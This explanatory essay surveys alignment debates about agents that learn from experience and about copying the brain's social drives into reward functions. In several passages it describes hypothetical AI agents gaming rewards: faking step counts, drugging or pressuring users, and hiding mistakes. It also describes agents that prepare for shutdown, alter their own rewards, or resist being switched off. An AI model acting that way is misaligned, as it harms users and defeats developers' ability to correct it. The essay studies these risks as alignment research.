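Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. But *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) argues that their rewards would teach an agent to produce the reward signal whether or not the person benefits. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep can drug the user, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction can pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

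He thinks adjusting a, b and c wouldn't help, because every combination of such signals rewards some kind of cheating. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". Developers can correct today's agents by switching them off and changing the reward, but an agent that plans well enough would expect this and prepare for it.

Byrnes also argues that an agent might not pursue its reward. Some people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own future rewards. We admire this in people, but if an AI agent did the same, the programmer who chose its reward function would have lost control of what it wants.

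Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping learner is a small, real example of an agent gaining reward without doing what its caregiver wanted, but it learned this by trial and error and had no plan to deceive anyone. A user would also notice a tracker on a paint shaker and complain, which is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind. Their method could therefore work well as long as mistakes are visible and reversible. Byrnes worries about the first mistake an agent can hide, and Silver and Sutton's proposal contains nothing designed to prevent that.

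In the comments, one reader suggested that developers might have to prevent this kind of cheating anyway to build extremely capable agents, which would make alignment easier. Byrnes replied that companies would probably fix the cheating in current models without new ideas, but he does not expect their usual trial and correction to keep working on much more capable agents.

Limiting an agent to short-term goals, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger but also rule out the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists but says that nobody, including him, knows what it is.

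### Copying the brain's teacher

Byrnes prefers to look for the missing motivation in the brain. *My AGI safety research* (December 2025) describes his plan to find out how human social instincts work and put something like them into an AI's reward function. His main argument is that at least some people with these instincts turn out wise and kind, so a similar design could work in principle.

Adam Marblestone, an AI and neuroscience researcher, supports this approach in an essay for Asterisk. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. Following Byrnes, he describes the brain as a learner with a teacher inside it. The learner is mostly the cortex, and the teacher is the set of innate drives, whose rewards determine what an animal learns. Marblestone suggests that differences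 in these rewards explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

The difficulty is the one that arose with infidelity, that genes can't specify where in the brain a learned idea will be. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests how an inborn circuit could respond to such learned ideas:

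1. Part of the brain learns to predict inborn reactions. For example, someone who is punched in the stomach cringes, and this part learns to expect a cringe whenever the person thinks "my stomach is getting punched".
2. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same brain cells, so it produces a weaker version of the same prediction.
3. The inborn circuit receives this prediction as a sign that someone else is hurt, without having to represent punches or other people, and responds with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

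Marblestone gives some biological evidence for this general picture. A 2023 study of mouse brains found that a disproportionate number of cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places the teacher. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which suggests many separate teaching signals. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song it has memorised from an older bird. The bird's brain therefore computes a reward from something it has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires.

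These findings show that brains have elaborate internal rewards, but they don't show that Byrnes has correctly explained compassion. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and expects that testing it would take major brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also says that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the theory has little relevance to AI safety. For now, the plan is an argument about what to build, and nobody has written the reward function.

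### Agents with something to lose

Researchers have tested much simpler built-in drives in artificial agents. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a reward based on bodily needs. In its simplest form, it is

reward = distance from the healthy level before acting − distance after acting

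Suppose an agent's healthy energy level is 10, a meal adds 3, and the reward is how much closer the meal brings the agent to 10. If the agent is at 4, eating cuts the distance from 6 to 3, for a reward of 3. If it is at 10, the same meal takes it to 13, for a reward of −3. Eating is therefore rewarded when the agent is hungry and penalized when it is full, without any text explaining hunger.

An agent with only its own needs has no reason to help anyone else. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested whether agents would learn to help if they could observe how badly off their partner was, or if the partner's condition also affected their own. In three simple environments, agents learned to help only in the second case.

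For example, suppose giving away some food lowers an agent's well-being by 1 point and spares its partner a loss of 4. An agent that only knows its partner is hungry loses 1 point by sharing. If it also feels half of its partner's hunger, it gains 2 points and loses 1, so sharing is worthwhile. Researchers can switch this shared feeling on and off to compare an agent that only knows about a need with one that is moved by it.

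These are toy experiments, and the solution might not work in a more capable agent. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't break the link to their partners, but a smarter agent might find breaking it easier than helping. An agent that needs energy would also have a selfish reason to compete with people for it or to resist being switched off.

Copying human instincts more fully would also require developers to decide which reactions to keep, because the circuit that Byrnes describes can produce spite as well as sympathy. Developers might not need to give an AI human-like motives at all if it reliably refuses to do harm. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes this view, but concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still look for ways around its own rules.

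Byrnes is also unsure that human social instincts would keep an AI kind. His biggest concern is that they may work as we would like only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. The agent might need those conditions for as long as it runs, and he doubts developers could provide them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he still calls these drives only a "possible jumping-off point".
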